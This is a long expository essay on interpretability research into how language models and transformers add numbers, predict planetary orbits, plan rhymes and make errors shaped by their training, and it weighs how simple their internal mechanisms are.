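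The carry procedure is the shortest theory to state and has the widest coverage. But a model that followed it exactly would never give a wrong answer, and GPT-J got 1,950 of the 10,000 sums wrong. Under two-part description length, those exceptions count against the theory's brevity. A defender of the theory could add that the model sometimes fails to carry, which would give 85 instead of 95.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. Forgotten carries could explain the low answers, but those answers should then be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this and found no significant difference.

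The helix helps explain errors of ten. The numbers 85 and 95 have the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so they differ only on the circle with period 100 and on the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J's scores for possible answers tended to rise and fall with a period of ten and to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why low answers were more common. They worked this out after seeing the errors, so it is partly accommodation, although the period of ten was already part of their account.

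Intervention experiments also provide evidence against carrying. In companion experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same team suppressed the features for the last digits in 36 + 59. This shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. In the carry procedure, the tens digit depends on the ones column, so disabling the last-digit path should have disrupted the estimate too.

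Another of their experiments doesn't distinguish a carry procedure from a separate estimate of the sum's size. In one academic citation, the model predicts a journal's year of publication by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the feature controls the last digit, but both 15 and 18 produce a carry, so the carry procedure would also give 1998. Replacing the 6 + 9 feature with one for 1 + 2 would be a better test. The model should then predict 1983 if it uses the carry procedure, since 1 + 2 produces no carry, and 1993 if it estimates the size separately.

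### One mechanism at three grains

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models add using neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say the models use an algorithm. But both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and found that roughly 1% of the neurons were enough for most correct answers. They may be describing many of the same neurons in different terms.

For example, suppose a neuron's input follows cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum. This is highest when s ends in 5 and lowest when s ends in 0. If the neuron activates only when its input is high, it will seem to follow the rule "the result ends in 5". A similar curve with a period of 100 will look like a rule about a range of results. The circles could therefore generate many of the heuristics, and a long list of rules would have a fairly short description. The parallel paths are also consistent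 with this explanation, since the circle of period 10 would provide the last digit, and the larger circle and the line would provide the rough size.

The fit is incomplete, though. Nikankin and colleagues' categories include remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, which don't match any of the four circles. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as only part of a more complex mechanism. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values from their formula, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. The formula is also long at the level of individual neurons, with 27 adjustable parameters for each one, or about 124,000 for the 4,587 neurons they studied.

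The helix gives a simple account of how a model represents numbers, but using it to explain what each neuron does takes a much longer description. The accounts conflict only where their predictions differ. For example, if neurons that respond to remainders after division by 7 matter for addition, the four circles can't be the whole mechanism. Researchers could test whether those neurons matter by switching them off.

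Different models may also add differently. The helix for the sum explained less of the behavior of Llama3.1-8B than of the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model likely uses modified algorithms. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models an open problem.

### Are many heuristics still a low mechanism?

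A heuristic is usually a quick rule that works often but not always. That describes the individual neurons well, but together they gave Llama3-8B 97% accuracy on addition with numbers up to 300. Whether this bag of heuristics is a lower mechanism than the carry procedure depends on how mechanisms are ranked. It is lower if they are ranked by how narrow their rules are, since each heuristic is narrower than the carry procedure. But some comparative psychologists hold that a process is simpler when it has fewer parts, and by that standard the bag of heuristics is the higher mechanism.

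Relying on a memorized table doesn't make a mechanism lower than carrying, because a child who carries also has to remember that 6 + 9 is 15. But the child then repeats one step that works for every column, while the model combines many partial results that happen to be enough over a certain range.

The model's rules also differ from those a skeptic adds after each failed prediction, because several of them apply to each problem and support the same answer. One rule can therefore correct another's imprecision. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls this an "interacting plurality". According to the paper, a model understands something if taking the model apart would justify trusting it, and a mechanism with many parts can meet that standard.

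Some of the parts apply more broadly than they seem to, including in settings that look nothing like a school exercise. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 + 9, which covers only one pair of last digits, was active in citations, tables of astronomical measurements and a column of costs.

Llama 3.1 8B also reuses its machinery for addition. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the model computes the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 into February. The research paper behind that post, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), traces the addition to 28 neurons and finds the same mechanism for days and hours. The theory is shorter because it needs only one adder for numbers, hours, days and months, just as a shared inner state could shorten the theory for the chimpanzees. However, the researchers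 had to make the activity on the circles many times stronger than normal to change the model's answers, which weakens the evidence. They also didn't test questions that count backward, such as which month comes four months before July.

The clearest remaining difference between GPT-J's method and carrying is the range of numbers each handles. Carrying handles a third digit by repeating the same step, but GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that it handles three-digit numbers separately. Its accuracy on addition was 80.5% with numbers up to 99 in one study but 23% with numbers up to 300 in the other. Part of that gap may come from the wording of the prompts, since only the first study included an instruction to output a number.

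## A model that predicts orbits without one law of force

The rule for planetary motion is even shorter than the rule for carrying. According to Newton's law of gravitation, two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with the force

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Johannes Kepler had already found that planets move in ellipses, and he could predict their positions without any law of force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also ends up with something like Newton's law.

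The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and one to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million weights and was trained on 20 billion tokens.

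The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. When the network continued an orbit for 100 steps, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

### How a model extrapolates

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a small set of examples of a new task, and studied how it generalized. They did not look for Newton's law in its internal activity. A few examples are consistent with many rules, so every learner has to favor some rules over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. They reasoned that if the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should favor rules based on masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

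Their test is easiest to follow in a much simpler world, a line with five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. After training a network to predict the next move, the researchers did the following:

1. They labeled each of the five positions 0 or 1 at random.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 lists of moves, each paired with the label of the walker's final position.
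3. They used the copy to label new lists.
4. They repeated this with 100 sets of examples, starting from the original network each time.

The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that tracks the walker's position should give them the same label in every copy. It should often give different labels to lists that end at different positions. Vafa and colleagues score these two properties separately, with 1 for perfect tracking and 0 for an uninformative model. Both scores are needed because a network that gives every list the label 0 would get a perfect score on the first.

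The transformer always predicted legal moves for the walker, but it scored only 0.48 on treating identical positions alike and 0.68 on distinguishing different ones. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

In Othello, 99.9% of the transformer's top predictions were legal moves, and its scores were 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer not trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so learning to predict moves did not improve either score. The trained transformer was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for other pairs.

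But learning to predict moves did help with other questions about the board. After fine-tuning to identify which color had more discs, the transformer already trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. This fits the evidence from probes that Othello-GPT keeps a record of each square. That record makes counting discs easier, but it may not help much with predicting a random label for a whole board.

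For the orbits, the researchers replaced the random labels with weighted sums of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned 100 copies and compared their predictions with those of a simple model that received these quantities directly. The copies often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in similar states.

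Unlike the version with the walker, this version of the test depends on which quantities the network uses to represent an orbit. Suppose it uses the size and shape of the ellipse and the planet's place on it. It could predict positions well, but a weighted sum of positions and velocities would be a complicated function of those quantities, so the network might extrapolate badly even though its own mechanism was compact.

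### Five formulas for one force

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force directly, using the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, with the true force given at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated one-planet systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search could combine the two masses and the distance with constants, addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials, in formulas of up to 20 symbols. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions and called each sample a galaxy.

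| Predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁ × m₂ × 1/(r × r) | 8 |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) | 14 |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) | 5 |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | 6 |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | 7 |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | 4 |

The last column gives each formula's length, counting each variable, constant and operation as one symbol. Four of the five formulas are shorter than Newton's law, but none makes physical sense. Three don't include distance. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, the formula for galaxy 2 is nearly constant, because no planet in the simulations had a mass greater than a thousandth of a solar mass.

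As a control, the researchers ran the same search on predictions from an "oracle", a program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The search recovered Newton's law in all five galaxies, so it could find the law when the predictions followed it.

The evidence does not fully support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. They drew all five samples at random from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so the network did not switch laws between galaxies. The results do suggest that no short formula in this vocabulary describes its predictions well, because a good formula should have appeared more than once. Either a patchwork of local rules, like the heuristics that language models use for arithmetic, or a single complicated function would explain that.

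### Could the network have known the masses?

There is a physical reason why the force might be hard to predict from an orbit. If m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the sun's, the planet's acceleration is

F / m₁ = G m₂ / r².

A planet ten times as heavy follows almost exactly the same path, although the sun pulls it ten times as hard, because the planet's own mass cancels out. The network was trained on paths, so representing the planets' masses, which varied by a factor of up to 10,000, would barely have improved its predictions. The oracle, by contrast, received the masses directly.

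Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Within one system, only the distance changes, so one known force is enough to calculate the others. But the network would have had to store a separate constant for each of 1,000 systems during fine-tuning.

A second experiment answers the objection better. The researchers trained another transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, each pair orbiting its common center of mass. The heavier body stays closer to that center, so the paths reveal the ratio of the masses. This network also did badly on the inductive-bias test, and the formula from its force predictions was

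F ∝ m₁ / eʳ.

This force correctly grows with one of the masses and weakens with distance, but it omits the other mass and weakens in the wrong way.

The researchers gave a similar task to three general-purpose language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The researchers described the planet and its sun in the prompt but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* gives the formulas as F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude.

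These formulas are simple, but the five solar systems provide only five values of each mass. In several of the systems, the force hardly changed along the recorded path, so a formula could fit most of the variation without including distance. The models could have stated Newton's law if asked. The experiment shows that they didn't apply it to unlabeled numbers, which is a failure of performance but not necessarily of competence.

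### What fine-tuning might destroy

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it might damage the mechanism that researchers want to find. *The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) makes this objection. If the objection is right, a fine-tuned network's bad force predictions don't show what the original network used to predict orbits.

Vafa and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning only for Othello. The transformer's two scores were 0.78 and 0.59 after 10 steps and 0.71 and 0.63 after 500. If fine-tuning gradually destroyed a good representation of the board, both scores should have been much better after 10 steps than after 500, but neither was. Fine-tuning could still have destroyed a good representation in the orbit model, where predicting forces took up to 10,000 steps.

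The paper's test examines how a model learns new tasks, while a probe examines what the model's activity contains. The paper focuses on learning because people adapt such models to new tasks. A network could compute gravitational forces internally and still fail the test if fine-tuning didn't make use of them. That failure matters to someone who wants to adapt the network, whatever the cause, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism behind the original predictions.

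### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with an unrelated list of numbers, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. They used a linear probe to read coordinates from these lists in the network that Vafa's team had released, and it reached an R² of only about 0.86. They argue that without an accurate map of space, the network can't calculate distances, let alone forces. They concede that the network might store the map in a nonlinear form, and its very accurate predictions suggest that it locates planets well somehow.

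More data or a larger network might not have helped much. In simplified experiments with 7,000 bins, adding more data brought diminishing gains, and representing each bin with a longer list of numbers made little difference. Reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. Small errors built up as these networks continued an orbit, but adding random noise to the positions during training made the networks much more stable. The networks represented different things depending on how many earlier positions they could use.

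Newton's law needs only the last two. If the positions are rₙ₋₁ and rₙ, measured from the sun, and the time step Δt is short, then

rₙ₊₁ ≈ 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁ − (Δt)² GM rₙ / |rₙ|³,

where M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the sun. In a transformer limited to two positions, linear probes read the force with an R² of about 0.999, but they read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse less well, at about 0.9.

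With 100 positions, the pattern reversed. Probes recovered the properties of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues conclude that this network fits an ellipse to the earlier positions and continues along it, as Kepler might have done. It also predicted orbits more accurately than the network with two positions. They attribute this to noise having less effect on an ellipse fitted to many points.

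These experiments show that a transformer can represent the force without a built-in formula for gravity, but the task was easier than the original. Every sun had the same mass, so the planet's acceleration depended only on its position. If the mass varied, two positions would not be enough to work out how strongly the sun pulls. The evidence also comes only from linear probes. A stronger test would change the two-position network's internal representation of the force and check whether the predicted path bends by the right amount.

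Other methods have recovered the law by building in more physics. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered Newton's law of gravitation using a network whose design already included his laws of motion. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) reports that symbolic regression has recovered force laws from networks' internal representations, but warns that researchers must check any such formula under conditions they did not use to find it.

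### A simple world, a simple mechanism and a simple theory

Newton's law of gravitation is short, but the mechanism a model uses to predict orbits may be short or long, and so may our theory of that mechanism.

The oracle from the force experiment shows that a system can have a simple theory without a simple mechanism. It stored many examples of states with their forces, and it predicted the force for a new state from the two most similar examples. The mechanism is a large table with a search procedure and contains no law of gravity, yet the theory of it fits in one sentence. Its predictions were close enough to the true forces for symbolic regression to return Newton's law. A formula recovered from a system's predictions therefore describes its outputs, but the system may not use that formula to produce them.

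| System | Mechanism | Theory of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A large table and a search for similar cases | One sentence |
| Liu and colleagues' network with two positions | Apparently calculates a force | Short, but based only on probes |
| Liu and colleagues' network with 100 positions | Apparently fits an ellipse | Short, but based only on probes |
| Vafa and colleagues' network | Unknown, possibly many local rules | No short one found so far |

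Two-part description length can favor "it uses Newton's law" as a summary of the last network's orbit predictions. But a theory of the network's mechanism also has to account for its force predictions, which this one does badly. A longer theory with many local rules might account for them better, but nobody has identified the rules.

A network can predict a simple world accurately even if its mechanism doesn't contain that world's simple law. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the network that represented the force less precisely predicted better. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so every path in their data was an ellipse that Kepler's laws could describe. Computing forces would be more useful for prediction if the training data included systems where ellipses fail, for example because two heavy planets pass close enough to disturb each other's orbits.

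## Next-token prediction: what a simple objective shows about the mechanism

Vafa's network learned about orbits by predicting the next token, just as Othello-GPT learned from moves and language models learn from text. People who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" often argue from this training to a conclusion about how the model works:

1. The training objective is simple, because it only asks for a good prediction of the next token.
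2. The model does what its developers trained it to do.
3. Therefore, the model works by a simple mechanism.

The argument uses "simple" in two senses. It calls the objective simple because it can be stated briefly, and the mechanism simple because it is supposedly unsophisticated. Step 2 doesn't connect these senses, because it describes what the model achieves and not how the model achieves it. Morgan's dog also had a simple aim, getting through the gate, and he could have achieved it by habit or by understanding the latch.

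### What the objective measures

For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, n.

Here p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the actual token at position t, given the tokens before it. The loss is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

The loss on a token depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Suppose one model adds 36 and 59 by carrying, another looks up the answer in a table of all two-digit sums, and a third combines a rough estimate with the last digit. If all three give "95" a probability of 0.9, they all have a loss of 0.15 bits on that token. The objective doesn't distinguish between the three methods, but training may still favor one because the network's design makes it easier to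 build, or because small changes to the weights reach it sooner.

Next-token prediction is also a broader task than it sounds. The probabilities of the successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole text, so L equals −log p(x₁, …, xₙ). Grzankowski and colleagues point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that next-token prediction on broad data includes many different tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and completing a syllogism is a logic problem.

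The objective can even reward a model for working out a later word first. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". Whether the next word should be "a" or "an" depends on the noun that follows. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "accountant", 0.1 to "auditor" and 0.2 to "bookkeeper" as that noun. It should then give "an" a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.3 bits if "an" comes next. A model that didn't use the noun and gave "an" a probability of 0.15, because "a" is more common in English, would have a loss of 2.7 bits.

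Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of several sizes on sentences where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a". The model with 14 billion chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and features for words like "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching these features off made it worse at choosing "an". In cases where a model had failed, they made the same kind of feature five times as strong, and the model then chose "an" much more often.

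### A short history and a long mechanism

Someone might reply that a complete description of a model's training is also a complete description of the model, so if the training is simple, the model must be too. The first part is nearly right. Suppose that training is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same weights. Then anyone with the training program, the data and the random seed could recreate the model exactly. (The seed is a number from which the computer generates all the "random" choices in training, such as the starting weights.) In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs something,

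K(weights) ≤ length of the training program + K(data) + length of the seed + c,

where c is a small constant for putting the parts together.

The objective takes about a line of the training program, and the seed may be only 64 bits, but the data can be enormous. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text that can be compressed to 3 bits per token. The data would take 45 trillion bits, while a list of the weights would take 128 billion. The description of the training is about 350 times as long as the list, so it places no useful limit on how complex the weights can be. If the data were "01" repeated 15 trillion times, the same objective could produce only weights with a short description. "It learned to predict text from the internet" sounds like a short explanation because it refers to the data without including them.

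Training runs often can't be repeated exactly. Computers round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which processors deliver their results. An exact description would have to record that order too, so it would be even longer.

Even a tight limit on the complexity of the weights would not guarantee a short theory of the mechanism. Othello-GPT learned from games of random legal moves, which a short program can generate from a seed. If someone recorded the seeds, that program and the training program would together describe the network's weights fairly briefly. But this description explains only where the weights came from. To find out how the network picks legal moves, someone would have to rerun the training and study the resulting network, as researchers did when they found that it uses a long list of heuristics.

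None of this shows that a language model's mechanism is complex. The bound is only an upper limit, and a network could learn something simple from complicated data.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also studied how it writes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen a rhyme before starting the line. According to Anthropic's summary of the 2025 study, the researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

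They found instead that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They then suppressed both features and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it affected the prediction of the last word only when they did it at the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line left out "like", which was no longer needed to introduce a comparison with an animal. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed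 some, or the model may not always plan.

These interventions are good evidence that the model sometimes does more than choose each word when it gets to it. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the result, because the model is proprietary. They used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For example, they averaged a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick", did the same for lines that rhyme with "pain", and took the difference between the two averages. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activity at a single token of a new poem.

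Pushing a model toward a different rhyme at the last word of the first line usually changed the rhyme in the second. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, the push produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. It could also change the words before the rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With a push toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

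To test whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply a new last word. The new word had the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme. About half of the 23 models were base models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. This matters because Claude 3.5 Haiku had received further training, so someone defending the inference could attribute its planning to that training.

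Other researchers have found less planning. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes the model to write both that word and something that leads up to it. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in their larger Qwen models. But when the researchers then tried to steer a model toward the new rhyme, the altered lines led up to it no better than the original ones. The models mostly began the second line with little planning and used information from the end of the first line only near the end of the second. This test may miss weak preparation, because the steering already pushes the model toward the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the steering when they tested the unfinished lines.

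Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the plan at the line break in four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In one set of experiments on Google's Gemma 2 2B, adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not reliably change the rhyme. He then replaced all of the model's activity at the line break with activity from a poem whose text up to that point differed only in the last word, which had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the activity alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

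Jacopin takes this as a limit on how far the Claude result generalizes, not as a refutation. His replacement also left the activity at the last word unchanged, so the model could still get the rhyme from that word. This would fit the results of Maar and colleagues, who could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word in all their models, but got a pronounced effect from intervening at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also reports that probes find more information about the rhyme at the line break in larger models. In the Gemma-3 family, its measure of this information rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-weight model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-weight model.

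The evidence so far suggests that smaller models mostly choose the rhyming word late, while larger ones sometimes plan for it in advance. Models of every size learned to predict the next token, so we can't infer from the objective which method a given model uses.

### Mistakes that fit the training

The training objective is a better guide to the mistakes a model makes. McCoy had already predicted from the imbalance in BERT's training data which sentence pairs would mislead it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used the problem the models were trained to solve, next-word prediction (autoregression), to predict where they would make mistakes.

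One of the tasks McCoy and colleagues gave language models was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. The decoding procedure is the same whatever the message says, so a program that followed it exactly would do equally well on every message. McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do better when the decoded message was probable English text. To test this, they took ordinary sentences from a news site and compared them with versions that had some words replaced by unlikely ones and the word order shuffled.

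| Model | Task | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Decode a shift of 13 | Probable answer: 51% | Improbable answer: 13% |
| GPT-4 | Reverse a list of words | Probable answer: 97% | Improbable answer: 53% |
| GPT-4 | Encode with a shift of 13 | Probable input: 21% | Improbable input: 11% |
| GPT-4 | Translate into Pig Latin | Common version: 42% | Rare version: 23% |
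| o1-preview | Decode a shift cipher | Probable answer: 92% | Improbable answer: 47% |

GPT-4's wrong answers were sometimes fluent sentences that had little to do with the message. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of probable answers with Bayes' rule:

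P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message).

If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every message except the correct one, and the probability of the message would not matter. A model that is slightly unsure of the cipher gives other messages a small chance, so messages in more ordinary English have an advantage. Suppose the correct message has a first factor of 0.9 and a probability of one in a billion, while a more natural but wrong message has a first factor of 0.001 and a probability of one in 100,000. The products are 0.9 billionths and 10 billionths, so the wrong message is about eleven times as probable.

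McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the model calculates these two factors. Many processes that combine an imperfect grasp of the cipher with good knowledge of English would make similar mistakes. A person reading smudged handwriting might also mistake an unusual word for a common one. The results count against the theory that GPT-4 shifts every letter correctly, but they don't show whether its actual method is simple or sophisticated. McCoy and colleagues also claim only that some examples are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them.

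The objective alone was also not enough to predict all of these results. McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted that a shift of 13 would be easier than a shift of 2, but this required knowing that a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text. They list the objective, the training data and the network's design as the factors that define the problem a model has to solve.

The same kind of reasoning can lead to a higher mechanism as well as a lower one. McCoy and colleagues give the example of Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later. We would expect these birds to have unusually good spatial memory, and in experiments they did better than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored food. Finding stored seeds is a simple task to describe, but it favors birds with a more capable memory.

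### The same errors in o1

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, its 2024 reasoning model, to solve problems. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of o1 on some of the same tasks. The model did much better than the older models on many of them, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable (see the last row of the table).

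On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task, possibly because it was too good at them for a difference to appear. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens to reason about the second letters. It also tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable.

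GPT-4 and o1 are old models, so these accuracies are weak evidence about current models. A newer model may make no mistakes on such short ciphers. Researchers would then need to use harder examples or count reasoning tokens to see whether the effect remains.

### Does the training history rule anything out?

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just". People usually say a language model does more than crunch numbers because training gave the number-crunching a purpose, predicting tokens. They argue that later training likewise gives token prediction a further purpose, such as answering questions. They compare this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started adapting it for children. By contrast, they consider WD-40 still a water displacer, although many people use it as a lubricant,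 because its makers never changed the basic product for that use.

This argument is about what a model is for rather than how it works. By this standard, a base model that prepares a rhyme would still be a next-token predictor, because nobody has adapted it for anything else. Another of their examples is closer to mechanism. Suppose one model learns to answer questions about baseball and another learns to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that can't explain why only the second can describe how to whisk an egg. The explanation has to include what each model learned from its data.

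In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the training history. They hold that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts ..." (quoted by Grzankowski and colleagues in *Deflating Deflationism*). They conclude that when readers find meaning in the text, only the readers are understanding anything. This rules out explanations in terms of the model's understanding from the start, rather than treating them as superfluous.

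The training data alone don't show whether a model represents the world or the reader, because that depends on the model's mechanism. Othello-GPT was given moves but never a picture of the board, yet it formed and used a record of the board. Grzankowski and colleagues think language models could similarly learn to represent people's intentions by predicting what people write. They find this especially plausible for models also trained on human ratings of their answers, since those ratings depend on what people want.

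Whether a model has communicative intent is harder to settle. Someone might hold that only a speaker with the right history, such as having talked with other people, can mean anything by a sentence. If that's right, no experiment on a model's internal activity could show that it has communicative intent, but it wouldn't follow that the mechanism is simple. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that we don't yet know enough cognitive science to say with confidence which histories are necessary for understanding.

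### Training that rewards whole answers

Step 1 of the inference is also out of date, because developers now train most leading models by reinforcement learning as well. In this stage, the model writes its own response y to a prompt, and a program or another model gives the whole response a score R(y). For a mathematics problem, the score might be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then tries to increase the average score,

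Σ p(y | prompt) × R(y), summed over all possible responses y.

There is no existing text for the model to match, so "it learned to predict the next token" describes only part of its training. The new objective is just as short and doesn't specify a mechanism either, so substituting it for the old one in step 1 would not fix the inference.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more than next-token training does. In next-token training, the model always receives the actual preceding words. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still receives "an" before making the next prediction, so the mistake doesn't make that prediction harder. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, so a wrong "a" stays in the sentence and the model has to continue from there.

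This is still a hypothesis. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally scored higher on measures of planning than their base versions, but that training often combines several methods. Researchers could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by running the couplet experiments on one model immediately before and after that stage.

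## "It's only pattern matching": from school arithmetic to research mathematics

Saying that a language model is only matching patterns is a claim about its mechanism, whereas calling it a next-token predictor describes its training. Experiments can therefore provide evidence for or against the pattern-matching claim. In 2024, people who made the claim could point to models that got school arithmetic wrong. By 2026 a model had solved a problem that no mathematician had, but people still disagreed about the claim, partly because "only pattern matching" covers several hypotheses, some of which allow a model to do far more than others.

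### School problems with new numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) makes one of the best-known cases for the pattern-matching explanation. It starts from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic operations. Some of these problems may have leaked into models' training data, so the researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models.

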